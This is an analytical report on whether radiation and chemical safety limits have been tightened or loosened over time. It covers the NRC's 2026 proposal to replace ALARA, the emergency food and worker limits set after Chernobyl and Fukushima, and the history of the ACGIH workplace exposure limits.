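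Average doses don't show the risk to the few workers near the limit. NCRP estimated in 1993 that each rem causes 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 people. At that rate, a worker who received 5 rem a year from age 18 to 65 would have a 9.4% chance of dying from cancer caused by the job, and a worker who received 2 rem a year would have a 3.8% chance. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist whom Pappas interviewed, estimates that the added lifetime risk of getting cancer is 20% for someone who receives the American maximum every year. The US workplace safety agency treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk.

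The United States also kept its limit for the lens of the eye. After reviewing the evidence on cataracts, ICRP estimated a threshold of about 0.5 gray (50 rem of X-rays), and in 2011 it cut its limit for workers from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. NCRP recommended 50 mSv in 2016. The NRC calls the findings preliminary and says its annual limit of 15 rem (150 mSv) is less than half the threshold. But that compares one year's dose with a threshold that a worker can reach over several years. If the doses add up, a worker who received the American limit every year would pass 50 rem in the fourth year.

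### The dispute over the linear no-threshold model

Both sides agree that high doses cause cancer, but they disagree about the effects of doses below roughly 100 mSv, the range that includes almost all workplace and public exposure.

Above about 100 mSv, deaths from solid cancers among the survivors rise in proportion to dose. Below that, any effect becomes hard to detect. Pappas reports the NRC's calculation that 1 mSv a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 20% to 20.35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need to follow about 200,000 exposed people and 200,000 otherwise identical unexposed people for their whole lives. At a tenth of the dose, they would need about 20 million in each group.

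Critics of the model argue that extending the line down to zero ignores the fact that cells detect and repair damaged DNA. Cells may also cope better with a dose spread over years than with the instantaneous dose the survivors received. Risk assessors partly allow for this by reducing the slope at low doses, but the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement. At very low doses, the margins of error also include no effect. ICRP warned in 1977 that the real risk at low doses might be lower than its deliberately cautious assumption implied.

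Some critics go further and claim low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. Three petitions to the NRC in 2015 relied heavily on it. The petitioners asked the agency to double the worker limit to 10 rem, raise the public limit to the same level, drop ALARA and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC refused in 2021, saying there was "no compelling evidence" for applying hormesis to radiation protection and no authoritative scientific advisory body supported it.

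In defence of the model, NRC staff wrote in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. They judged that the body's defences are efficient but can be bypassed. Large studies of nuclear workers also suggest that low doses increase cancer risk, according to Pappas. These studies are especially relevant because workers, unlike the survivors, accumulate their doses slowly. Libby McClure, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, argues that researchers have underestimated the effects on the public, so the model could instead understate the risk.

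If radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, that might not change the limit much. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC found that any threshold is probably no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual dose American workers may receive, so allowing 5 rem would still mean accepting some risk. A threshold would matter much more for ALARA, because spending money to reduce a dose from 0.2 to 0.1 rem would save nobody if both doses were below it.

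The evidence supports the linear model reasonably well at doses near the limits, but much less well at the lower doses where ALARA mostly applies. In 1991, the NRC described its use of the model as a policy choice made in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold, and that is still a fair description.

### The US attempt to loosen

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called the linear no-threshold model "flawed". It directed the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which operators would need to do nothing more. The order was part of a plan to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

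The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and former weapons sites, acted first. It removed ALARA from its radiation protection framework in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department's stated reasons included reducing "economic and operational burdens".

The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July. It declined to go as far as the order had invited it to. The NRC found no alternative to the linear model that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation, and it concluded that the evidence did not support a fixed safe threshold for cancer. The proposal therefore keeps the model and the basic limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. But it would replace ALARA with the graded approach and loosen several related rules:

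- Operators would not have to try to reduce a public dose already below 0.25 mSv a year. Between 0.25 and 1 mSv, they could weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit.
- Workers could exceed certain annual limits under set conditions, provided that their total over several years stayed within a cap.
- Operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases.
- The objective of 0.03 mSv a year for wastewater would disappear, and the level that calls for action would be 0.25 mSv.

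At a public meeting in August, NRC staff denied that they would stop caring about doses below 0.25 mSv. They said operators would still have to measure and record releases down to zero, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

The NRC mainly argues that operators and inspectors have forgotten the word "reasonably". Without a clear stopping point, it says, operators spend heavily to reduce tiny doses, and inspectors may enforce the rule inconsistently. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees and told Pappas that "people just drove doses as low as possible".

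One way to decide when to stop reducing dose is to limit how much to spend per unit of dose avoided. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports an example threshold of $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC's calculation implies about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, so this threshold works out to roughly $10 million per death prevented. The NRC says companies typically spend considerably more than its recommended value.

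Whether doses would rise is less clear. NRC chairman Ho Nieh doesn't expect major changes at existing large reactors, and the proposal lets operators keep their current programmes. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses are now well below 0.25 mSv, but that he isn't sure they will stay there without regulatory pressure.

The NRC estimates that the industry would save $9.53 million a year. If all of this came from dropping measures that cost at least $5,200 per person-rem avoided, the total dose would rise by at most about 1,800 person-rem a year, implying roughly one extra cancer death. The increase could be larger, because operators could also drop cheaper measures wherever public doses are below 0.25 mSv.

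The NRC doesn't claim to have learned that radiation is safer, so it is hard to call the proposal a justified loosening. The agency acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient to reject the linear model, and it justifies the proposal on grounds of cost, clarity and enforcement. If doses rise as a result, the change is erosion. The proposal also removes the practice that made it easier to defend keeping the 50 mSv limit when the ICRP lowered its own to 20.

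The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 July and accepted comments until 31 August. More than 550 people joined the August meeting, where several said they needed more time. The agency had already rejected requests for an extension because, as Nuclear News reported, a delay would interfere with carrying out the executive order on time. McDermott said in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a separate licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, which suggests that the radiation rule was still a proposal then.

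## What happened to radiation limits set in an emergency?

Governments usually intend radiation limits set in a crisis to be temporary. Japan replaced its emergency food limit with a stricter one after a year, but Norway's caesium limits lasted 38 years, and the European Community's "interim" import limits still applied, unchanged, in 2020. Special dose ceilings for emergency workers came down much faster.

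Most of the food limits concern radioactive caesium, measured in becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg). One becquerel is one atom decaying per second. *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat* (Komperød, Østmo and colleagues, 2026) gives a dose of about 1 mSv for a person who eats 80,000 becquerels of caesium-137. This figure can be used to check how strict a limit was for the people who ate the food.

| Limit | First emergency value | What happened next |
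|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in the body, US | 0.3 microcuries (1944) | 0.06, then 0.03 at one site (1945) |
| Food imports, European Community | 600 Bq/kg, 370 for milk and baby food (1986) | Same values renewed up to 2020 |
| Reindeer meat, Norway | 600 Bq/kg (June 1986) | 6,000 (November 1986), 3,000 (1994), no limit (2025) |
| Reindeer meat, Sweden | 300 Bq/kg (1986) | 1,500 (1987) |
| Sheep, UK | 1,000 Bq/kg (1986) | Controls ended (2012) |
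| Most foods, Japan | 500 Bq/kg (March 2011) | 100 (April 2012) |
| Emergency workers, Japan | 250 mSv (March 2011) | Back to 100 (late 2011) |
| Schools, Japan | 20 mSv a year (April 2011) | Stricter guideline (August 2011) |
| Return of residents, Japan | 20 mSv a year (2011) | No change |

### Plutonium in the Manhattan Project

In 1944, workers on the American atomic bomb project were handling plutonium, and nobody knew how much a person could safely carry in the body. The project took the existing limit for radium, which also collects in bone, and calculated how much plutonium would give off energy at the same rate as that amount of radium. The answer was 5 micrograms, or about 0.3 microcuries (a microcurie is 37,000 becquerels).

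The radium limit included a safety factor of ten, but the calculation of the plutonium limit included no extra margin for the possibility that plutonium was more harmful than radium for the same energy. In 1945, animal experiments compared how toxic the two metals were and where they settled in the body. The project then cut its plutonium limit to a fifth of its earlier value, 0.06 microcuries. Hanford, which made plutonium in reactors, lowered its limit to 0.03 microcuries.

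The first limit lasted about a year, but later limits stayed close to Hanford's. The Chalk River conference recommended 0.03 microcuries in 1949, ICRP chose 0.04, and the mid-1990s limits on inhaled plutonium still allowed about the same amount in the body. The cuts came at an awkward time for the project, since a lower limit meant taking workers off plutonium sooner. New evidence showed that the first guess was too lax, and nothing in this history suggests that cheaper controls or public pressure prompted the cuts.

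### The European Community's interim import limits

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the European Community restricted food imports from outside its borders. On 30 May, the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1707/86* (1986) replaced those restrictions with maximum caesium levels so that trade could resume. In December 1987, the Council still called these levels "interim" and had already extended them.

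Later versions also had expiry dates. One was due to lapse on 31 March 2000, but the European Union extended it because some products from the worst-affected countries still exceeded the limits. Wild mushrooms were a particular problem because forests recycle caesium between soil and plants. The European Union later found that contamination in mushrooms had hardly declined since the accident and might have risen in some species. It also judged that the 1986 risk assessment was still valid.

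Another version of the post-Chernobyl food import rules expired on 31 March 2020 and was replaced by a new regulation, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Import of food and feed following accident at Chernobyl*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1158* (2020) keeps the limits at 370 Bq/kg for milk and baby food and 600 Bq/kg for everything else. Expert opinions in 2018 and 2019 had found these levels adequate.

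Expiry dates led officials to review the limits but not to change them. Exporters and mushroom pickers outside the Community bore much of the cost, which may have made renewal easier, though the contamination was real and the experts supported the limits.

In December 1987 the Community also adopted a procedure and a set of food limits for future nuclear emergencies, which a British minister described in Hansard (1988).

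### Reindeer meat in Norway and Sweden

Norway had no limits for radioactivity in food when the fallout arrived. In May 1986 it chose a temporary limit of 300 Bq/kg for caesium-137, according to Skuterud's *Living with an existing exposure situation due to accidental contamination*. Officials began working out a more permanent limit based on what Norwegians were eating. But in June they adopted limits agreed with other Nordic countries and in line with the Community's: 370 Bq/kg for milk and baby food and 600 Bq/kg for other foods. These also covered caesium-134, so they aren't directly comparable with the May limit.

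Reindeer eat mostly lichen in winter, and lichen absorbs fallout. Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud (2026), in *The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident*, report that reindeer meat in central and southern Norway averaged 50,000 to 60,000 Bq/kg in the winter after the accident. Under the limit of 600 Bq/kg, the authorities would have had to condemn 85% of the country's reindeer meat. In November 1986 they raised the limit for reindeer to 6,000 Bq/kg.

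A dose calculation supported the higher limit of 6,000 Bq/kg for reindeer meat. The average Norwegian ate about half a kilogram of it a year, which at that limit would contain 3,000 becquerels and give a dose of about 0.04 mSv. A limit for basic foods has to protect people who eat hundreds of kilograms of them a year, so 600 Bq/kg was far stricter than necessary for a food that most people rarely ate.

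The new limit wasn't stricter than necessary for the Sámi herders, whose winter diet relied on reindeer. A herder could reach 1 mSv by eating 13 kg of meat at that limit. The authorities therefore advised herders to keep their intake below 400,000 becquerels in the first year (about 5 mSv) and 80,000 in later years. They also supplied cleaner meat from the north, paid towards uncontaminated feed and measured the caesium in herders' bodies. Skuterud reports that these measures reduced the herders' doses from food by 80–90% in the first year and by about 73% over 1986–2009.

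This arrangement depended on herders distinguishing between the two limits. Tomkiv and colleagues note that many herders in Sweden used the limit for sale as their own safety threshold. A Norwegian herder who did that could have eaten far more caesium than the advice allowed.

Economic pressure also mattered. The state was compensating herders for condemned animals at market prices, and some South Sámi herders suspected that it had raised the limit to save money. They also asked how meat above 600 Bq/kg could be a health hazard one month and safe the next. Liland, explaining the official rationale, says that a limit of 600 Bq/kg would have ended reindeer herding in Norway and led to the extinction of Sámi culture.

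Loosening the limit was probably justified for ordinary consumers, although officials could have done the same calculation in June and acted only when most of the meat was about to go to waste. The herders lost the protection of the stricter limit and had to rely on advice, monitoring and their own work. They built fences, slaughtered animals before they were fully grown and collected clean lichen 300–500 km away. The compensation did not cover all the extra labour.

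The authorities had intended to lower the limit once contamination fell, although they didn't say so explicitly in 1986. They halved it to 3,000 in 1994, after most of the short-lived caesium-134 had decayed. Reviews in 2001 and 2009 considered lowering it to 1,500 but concluded that the benefit wouldn't justify the cost. Skuterud estimates that the limit of 3,000 led to about one more cancer for every six years of meat production than a limit of 600 would have. Herders also opposed a cut, which one called "comparable to a new Chornobyl" at a meeting in 2008. They would have had to start feeding and fencing again, and they feared that customers would think the meat had been dangerous all along.

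Norway abolished its Chernobyl limits for all foods on 1 January 2025. By then they mainly affected sheep farmers. In *Gjennomgang av radioaktivitetsforvaltningen for mat etter Tsjernobyl-ulykken* (2021), Mattilsynet, the food authority, weighed the cost of testing against a 2017 risk assessment. The assessment found that lifetime cancer risk might rise from low to moderate for someone who ate 52 kg of highly contaminated lamb every year, but the average Norwegian eats 3.5 kg. Norway now keeps emergency limits that match the EU's ready for the next accident.

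One smaller revision fits the benchmark especially well because it removed a precaution that was reasonable in 1986 but that better evidence made unnecessary. After the accident, the authorities halved the recommended limit on caesium intake for children and for pregnant and nursing women because they weren't sure whether children were more sensitive. Komperød and colleagues explain that research has since shown that children are not more sensitive to caesium, so the same advice now applies to everyone.

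After the Chernobyl accident, Sweden set a limit of 300 Bq/kg for all food. *Consequences of the Chernobyl accident for reindeer husbandry in Sweden* (Åhman, Åhman and Rydberg, 1990) reports that 71% of the reindeer slaughtered in the 1986/87 season exceeded it. In Västerbotten, 137 of about 17,000 carcasses passed. In May 1987 the food agency raised the limit to 1,500 Bq/kg for reindeer, game and freshwater fish, and 72% of reindeer carcasses passed the following season. The state paid for rejected meat, the animals' weight loss and extra feed.

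Sweden has not reversed the increase. Livsmedelsverket's *Cesium-137 i svamp, hjortron och rådjurskött i Sverige 2023* gives the same two limits and bases them on how much of each food people eat and a maximum dose of 1 mSv a year from food. But the agency stopped official testing of reindeer on 1 July 2022, according to Livsmedelsverket's *Cesium*, so enforcement of the limit now depends more on the industry's own checks.

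### British sheep

Britain kept its limit for sheep at 1,000 Bq/kg but reduced the area under restriction. The restrictions originally covered 9,800 farms and more than 4 million sheep. By 2012 they covered only 335 farms, nearly all of them in North Wales, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012).

Farmers in a restricted area had to have their sheep scanned before moving them. Any animal above the limit got a paint mark and could not go to slaughter for at least three months, while it grazed on cleaner land. In England and Wales, a farm could leave the scheme only if every sheep in the flock passed in two consecutive years.

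The Food Standards Agency eventually calculated doses for people who bought all their lamb from one affected farm, ate 20 kg a year and happened to get unusually contaminated meat. The average dose was below 0.09 mSv a year, and the highest was 0.21 mSv. Testing hardly reduced these doses. Even 20 kg of meat at the limit would give about 0.25 mSv.

Testing cost the agency about £320,000 a year, and the government paid farmers another £335,000 or so. The payment of £1.30 per sheep had not risen since 1986, so farmers were bearing more and more of the cost. Some Welsh farmers accepted that the meat was safe but still wanted to keep the controls because they worried that shoppers would doubt it.

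The last restrictions on sheep ended on 31 May 2012 (Food Standards Agency, 2012). Lifting them was justified and seems to have come late. The limit of 1,000 Bq/kg had been useful when many sheep exceeded it, but for years afterwards the rules still depended on whether individual animals were above it rather than on the dose anyone would get from eating them.

### Japan's food limits after Fukushima

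Japan had no caesium limit for domestic food before the Fukushima accident. It introduced provisional limits on 17 March 2011, six days after the earthquake and tsunami. They allowed 500 Bq/kg in grain, vegetables, meat, eggs and fish, and 200 Bq/kg in milk and drinking water. These limits were meant to keep doses from food below 5 mSv a year.

Japan's Food Safety Commission reviewed the limits afterwards. According to a timeline from the Ministry of the Environment, it reported on 29 March that 10 mSv a year was not inappropriate in an emergency and that 5 mSv was on the safe side. The government kept the values while a fuller assessment went ahead.

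On 1 April 2012, Japan cut its limit for radioactive caesium in most foods from 500 to 100 becquerels per kilogram. A table from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also gives limits of 50 for milk and baby food and 10 for drinking water. The Ministry of the Environment's *Standard Limits Applied from April 2012* explains that the permitted dose from food fell from 5 mSv a year to 1, which accounts for the fivefold cut in the main limit.

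The Tokyo Metropolitan Government told residents that food within the provisional values was already safe, and that the new limits were for "further food safety and peace of mind". Japan had not discovered that 500 Bq/kg was dangerous, but it could accept less risk because most food could meet a stricter standard after the first weeks.

The US allows 1,200 Bq/kg and the international food code 1,000, according to Synodos, a Japanese commentary site. Comparing limits also requires knowing how much contaminated food people are expected to eat. Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries says the country's 2012 limits are based on the assumption that half of all food is contaminated. A Norwegian adult consumes about 890 kg of food and drink a year, not counting water. If half of it contained 100 Bq/kg, the dose would be nearly 0.6 mSv, about fifteen times the dose from half a kilogram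 of reindeer meat at 6,000 Bq/kg.

Producers and taxpayers paid for the stricter limit. According to Godo, the agriculture ministry began buying rice with between 100 and 500 Bq/kg for disposal as soon as the health ministry announced the change, months before it took effect. Fukushima's fishing cooperatives had already stopped coastal fishing and resumed it one species at a time, only when samples were well below the limit.

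Britain applied the limit of 100 to Japanese imports too. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident UK Import Radiological Risk Assessment* (2021) examined what would happen without it. In the agency's *Fukushima import controls* (2022), officials proposed ending the special controls because ordinary food law would be enough.

### Workers and residents

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's limit for workers in a nuclear emergency was 100 mSv. The government raised it to 250 mSv on 14 March 2011 so that crews could stay longer at the damaged reactors. No new evidence had shown that radiation was less harmful, but the government accepted more risk to workers because losing control of the plant could have harmed many more people. At the rate the NRC uses, the additional 150 mSv would raise a worker's chance of dying from cancer by about 0.75 percentage points.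 Six workers received more than 250 mSv. The government restored the old limit for new workers in November and for almost everyone else in December.

The limit returned to normal, but in 2016 Japan changed its standing rules to allow the improvised 250 mSv limit again in a future emergency.

The Soviet Union also reduced its emergency limits in stages. It allowed clean-up workers up to 250 mSv in 1986 and had returned to a limit of 50 mSv a year by 1988. Its limit for residents of contaminated areas was 100 mSv in the first year, 30 in the second, and 25 in each of the next two.

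Japan's limit for schools fell because of protest. In April 2011, the education ministry said that children could use playgrounds where the radiation was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It assumed that a child spent 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 hours in a wooden building that let in 40% of the radiation:

3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv a year

Parents objected that the guideline was twenty times the ordinary public limit, and a government adviser resigned over it. In May the ministry said it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school, and in August, four months after the original guideline was issued, it replaced the hourly figure with 1 microsievert.

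The same 20 mSv has lasted much longer as the test for whether evacuated residents may go home. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear International, in *Dosed by Chernobyl and atomic tests, reindeer and their herders are carrying* (2018), accuses Japan of changing the standard to make Fukushima look habitable. That is partly unfair, because before the accident ICRP had already recommended a range of 1 to 20 mSv a year for people living with contamination. But ICRP also advises governments to choose a value in the lower part of the range and work towards 1 mSv. Japan lets people return at the top of the range and treats 1 mSv as a long-term goal with no deadline.

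## Did workplace chemical limits get stricter?

Workplace chemical limits have mostly become stricter, but slowly. The average limit fell on six of eight national and expert lists between the mid-1990s and 2005, and some American advisory limits are now a hundredth or less of their original value. US legal limits are the main exception, because most of them still come from a list published in 1968.

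That list came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which had promised in 1946 to make annual revisions. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private body and cannot compel employers to follow its limits, which it calls threshold limit values (TLVs). Many governments copied TLVs in the 1950s and 1960s, so a mistake by one volunteer committee could become law in several countries.

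### Counting the changes

*Occupational exposure limits: A comparative study* (Schenk, Hansson and colleagues, 2008) collected lists of exposure limits from 18 organisations, and older versions of eight of them. To measure the overall level of a list, the study divided each limit by the value for the same substance on a reference list and took the geometric mean of the ratios. This average treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite. If one limit falls from 10 to 5 parts per million (ppm) and another rises from 10 to 20, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, or no change. An ordinary average would be 1.25, which would look like an overall rise.

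| List | Period | Change in the whole list | Yearly change in limits on both versions | Years to halve at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACGIH | 1995–2005 | −16% | −1.5% | 45 |
| Australia | 1995–2005 | −12% | −0.7% | 104 |
| Finland | 1993–2005 | −31% | −2.0% | 34 |
| Germany | 1995–2005 | −29% | −2.6% | 26 |
| Japan (expert society) | 2000–2005 | −5% | 0 | – |
| Poland | 1998–2005 | +25% | −0.04% | 1,569 |
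| Sweden | 1996–2005 | +2% | −0.5% | 139 |
| UK | 1995–2005 | −19% | −1.4% | 48 |

A list's average can change just because substances are added or removed. Poland's average rose by a quarter although the country hardly changed its existing limits, and Japan's fell although the society revised none. The yearly change excludes additions and withdrawals, so it better shows what happened to existing limits. By that measure, seven lists became stricter, though Poland's only barely, and none became looser.

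Schenk and colleagues write that when authorities revise a limit, "decreases are much more common than increases", though they give averages rather than a count of each. The ideal committee would do the opposite, loosening the limit in about 83% of its revisions.

Most limits did not change in a typical year. Rappaport (1993), in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility*, found that the median TLV on the 1991–92 list was 16.5 years old and that three quarters were more than ten years old. For 27 substances whose limits ACGIH was planning to change, reductions between 1946 and 1988 had typically been by a factor of 2 to 2.5, while the median for 1989–91 was a factor of 7.5. Because the sample contains only substances already up for revision, it shows that cuts had become larger but not whether they had become more common. The larger cuts seemed to apply only to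 carcinogens.

Swedish limits nearly stopped falling after the mid-1990s. From 1969 to 1994, they fell fast enough to halve every 17 years, but at the pace of 1996–2005, halving would take 139 years. Schenk and colleagues suggest that Sweden may already have lowered its highest limits, and that further cuts may no longer have seemed worth the cost.

Regulators removed some limits rather than changing them. Between 1995 and 2005, Germany removed 98 substances from its list and the UK removed 138, according to Schenk, Hansson and colleagues in *Are occupational exposure limits becoming more alike within the European Union?* (2008). Germany suspected that many of its old limits had never been based on health, and the UK lacked evidence that some of its limits protected anyone. Removing such a limit ends a false assurance but leaves inspectors with no limit to enforce until it is replaced.

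It is also hard to tell how safe the limits on any of these lists are. Finland describes its limits as concentrations known to be hazardous, while most other countries describe theirs as safe or acceptable. Yet Finland's limits are lower, on average, than those on most other lists.

### Benzene, vinyl chloride and beryllium

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, trace its TLV from 100 ppm in 1946 to 50 in 1947, 35 in 1948 and 25 in 1957. ACGIH proposed 10 ppm in 1968 but did not adopt it until 1977. The limit fell to 0.5 ppm in 1997 and 0.02 ppm in 2024. It is now a five-thousandth of its 1946 level, equivalent to halving about every six years.

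These cuts did not closely follow the evidence. In 1942, before the first TLV, a researcher described benzene as almost certainly a cause of leukaemia. In 1986, ACGIH's published justification for the 10 ppm limit still cited an unpublished 1975 study that had found no excess deaths among benzene workers at Dow Chemical. The same researchers had since found excess leukaemia deaths in that group. By 1986, four of the workers had died from one type of leukaemia, when 0.9 deaths would have been expected. The workers' average exposure was about 5.5 ppm, roughly half the TLV.

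Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, had a TLV of 500 ppm until 1971. In 1961, Dow's toxicologist Theodore Torkelson had reported effects in animals at 100 ppm and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. ACGIH's committee proposed that limit in 1966, but at a meeting with its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, 50 company representatives said it might be too low. Torkelson himself then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change. In 1971 it set the limit at 200 ppm.

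In 1974, it emerged that workers exposed to vinyl chloride had died of a rare liver cancer, and that animals had developed the same tumours at 250 and even 50 ppm. So the limit the committee had shelved would have left no safety margin either. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets legally binding limits, cut its limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm within the year. The industry met the new limit and soon resumed growing. ACGIH followed in 1977 with a TLV of 5 ppm.

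Beryllium, a light metal used in nuclear weapons and aircraft, had a limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air from 1949. The people who set it had little data on how much of the dust causes lung disease. US law kept this limit until 2017, when OSHA reduced it to 0.2, although there had been warning signs for decades. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) reports that the studies ACGIH cited in 1976 to support its limits included data on 372 people exposed to beryllium at or below the TLV, and that 93 of them had been harmed.

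For several hazards that OSHA studied itself, its limits were stricter than ACGIH's by the end of 1987:

| Substance | TLV | OSHA limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene, ppm | 10 | 1 |
| Vinyl chloride, ppm | 5 | 1 |
| White asbestos, fibres per cubic centimetre | 2 | 0.2 |
| Lead, micrograms per cubic metre | 150 | 50 |

This is surprising because OSHA has to consider whether employers can meet a limit, whereas ACGIH says it considers only health. If both had applied their stated principles to the same evidence, ACGIH's TLVs should have been lower.

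The first threshold limit value (TLV) for asbestos, 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air, came from tentative recommendations in a 1938 government study and remained in place through 1970, despite evidence that it was too high. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that people knew it was inadequate when it was first proposed. By 1964, according to Castleman and Ziem, nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying from cancer or lung scarring caused by their work, after average exposures of about the TLV.

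### The limits that went up

ACGIH raised some TLVs, and few of the increases had good evidence behind them.

In 1948, British researchers reported high rates of lung and skin cancer at a factory that made arsenic sheep dip. The same year, ACGIH raised its arsenic limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre and gave no reason. ACGIH later cited the experience of a smelting company, whose medical director had sent the committee a confidential report. His data, published in 1963, showed more lung cancer among the company's workers than among other men in the state. OSHA set a limit of 10 micrograms in 1978. The 1948 increase counts as erosion because the new evidence at the time pointed to harm.

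ACGIH raised the limit for lead from 150 to 200 micrograms in 1957, saying that long industrial experience had shown no harmful absorption at the old limit. It gave no reference for this, and in later editions of its written reasons it noted that many industries had found 150 hard to achieve. General Motors was using 150 as its own guideline in 1970, and ACGIH had returned to that figure by 1973.

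The TLVs for the lead compounds in petrol were 75 micrograms in 1967, when Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's leading medical expert, wrote privately to Stokinger about them. He said that he would not risk exposing a group of men to such conditions, and that nobody in the industry applied the figure. He wanted the committee to drop the limits quietly, but it announced that it might lower them and asked manufacturers for data. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to higher concentrations had close to normal levels of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise one limit to 100 micrograms and the other to 150.

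ACGIH's 1982 increase in its limit for trimethyl phosphite, which can damage the eyes, looks more justified. It raised the limit from 0.5 to 2 ppm after Mobil examined 179 workers and found no changes in their eyes. This is at least evidence of safety from people with known exposures, although Castleman and Ziem could not tell whether Mobil ever published it. A tenfold increase for silica fume in 1992 is more doubtful. Schenk and colleagues cite a later review that concluded the evidence supported a limit of 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, not the 2 milligrams ACGIH had adopted.

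### Health or what industry could already do?

A table that ACGIH's committee presented in 1942 carried a warning that it was "not to be construed as recommended safe concentrations", according to *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011). By the 1980s, ACGIH was saying that nearly all workers could be exposed to chemicals at the TLVs day after day without harm. Two groups of critics checked that claim against the committee's files and references.

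Castleman and Ziem reviewed the reasons ACGIH published in 1986 for its limits on nearly 600 substances, looking for unpublished letters, reports and telephone calls from companies. They judged from the text that this material was important for 89 substances and was the only basis for the limit for another 15, a total of 104, or more than a sixth of the list. When they tried to obtain the originals from companies, ACGIH and government files, they found far fewer than half.

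Some of this material was weak. A statement that years of experience in the rubber industry had revealed no harm from zinc stearate dust was not based on any organised study of workers. ACGIH reported that a compound containing iron had killed none of the six rats it was tested on. According to the manufacturer's report, the testicles of all six had also shrunk, but it's unclear whether the committee ever saw this.

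Company employees also drafted the case for limits on their own products. *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (Castleman and Ziem, 1994) lists more than 40 Dow products that the committee assigned to Torkelson, and 20 DuPont products assigned to DuPont staff. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry members often recommended limits well above those used in their own plants. His example was ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze. Its limit was 100 ppm, a concentration that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds.

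Castleman and Ziem admit that other experts would have drawn up a somewhat different list, because they had to judge which communications were important. A limit that relied on company data was also not necessarily wrong. Before 1970 companies held most of the data on what workers breathed, so the committee had few other sources. The study shows that outsiders could not check many of the limits, but it does not show that the limits were too high.

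To test the limits themselves, Roach and Rappaport started with the 225 TLVs from 1976 for which ACGIH had cited some human evidence, and obtained about 80% of the published studies. They kept the studies that reported both how much of the substance people had breathed in and how many had been affected. This left 158 groups exposed to 70 substances, typically with 10 or 11 people in each group.

If a limit marks the edge of safety, few people should be affected below it and more above it. Roach and Rappaport found something quite different:

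- Of the people exposed at or below the TLV, 17% had been affected. For substances whose limit was meant to prevent irritation, the figure was 53%.
- How far a group's exposure was above or below the TLV explained less than 1% of the variation in the share of people affected.
- The concentrations measured in the studies explained 26% of the variation in the limits themselves. A typical TLV was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies.

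Roach and Rappaport repeated the analysis with the 1986 edition, using only studies that seemed to include exposures at or below the threshold limit value (TLV). In those studies, 14% of the people exposed at or below the limit had been affected, and measured concentrations now explained 61% of the variation in the limits. They concluded that TLVs represented what the committee thought industry could achieve.

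The 17% figure depends heavily on one group of 1,182 people exposed to the explosive tetryl. This group makes up over 40% of the total, and only 4% of them were affected. Without them, the share rises to 27%. Many of the other effects were mild, such as a sore throat, and many occurred in small groups of volunteers.

The link between limits and measured exposures also has a more innocent explanation. Employers take more care with very toxic chemicals, so these tend to have both low limits and low measured exposures, even if the committee looks only at health. A committee that wanted to justify a limit would also naturally cite studies done near that concentration.

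For 28 substances, Roach and Rappaport compared the effect that the TLV was supposed to prevent with the findings of the studies the committee cited. For 21 of them, the studies had reported adverse effects in people exposed below the limit. ACGIH set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide, a bleaching gas, to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis. The study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to less than that. The committee believed that a limit of 25 ppm for benzene would prevent serious blood changes, but 6 of 47 workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm had low haemoglobin. The cited studies were consistent with the committee's statements in only five cases, and by 1990 ACGIH had lowered three of those five limits anyway.

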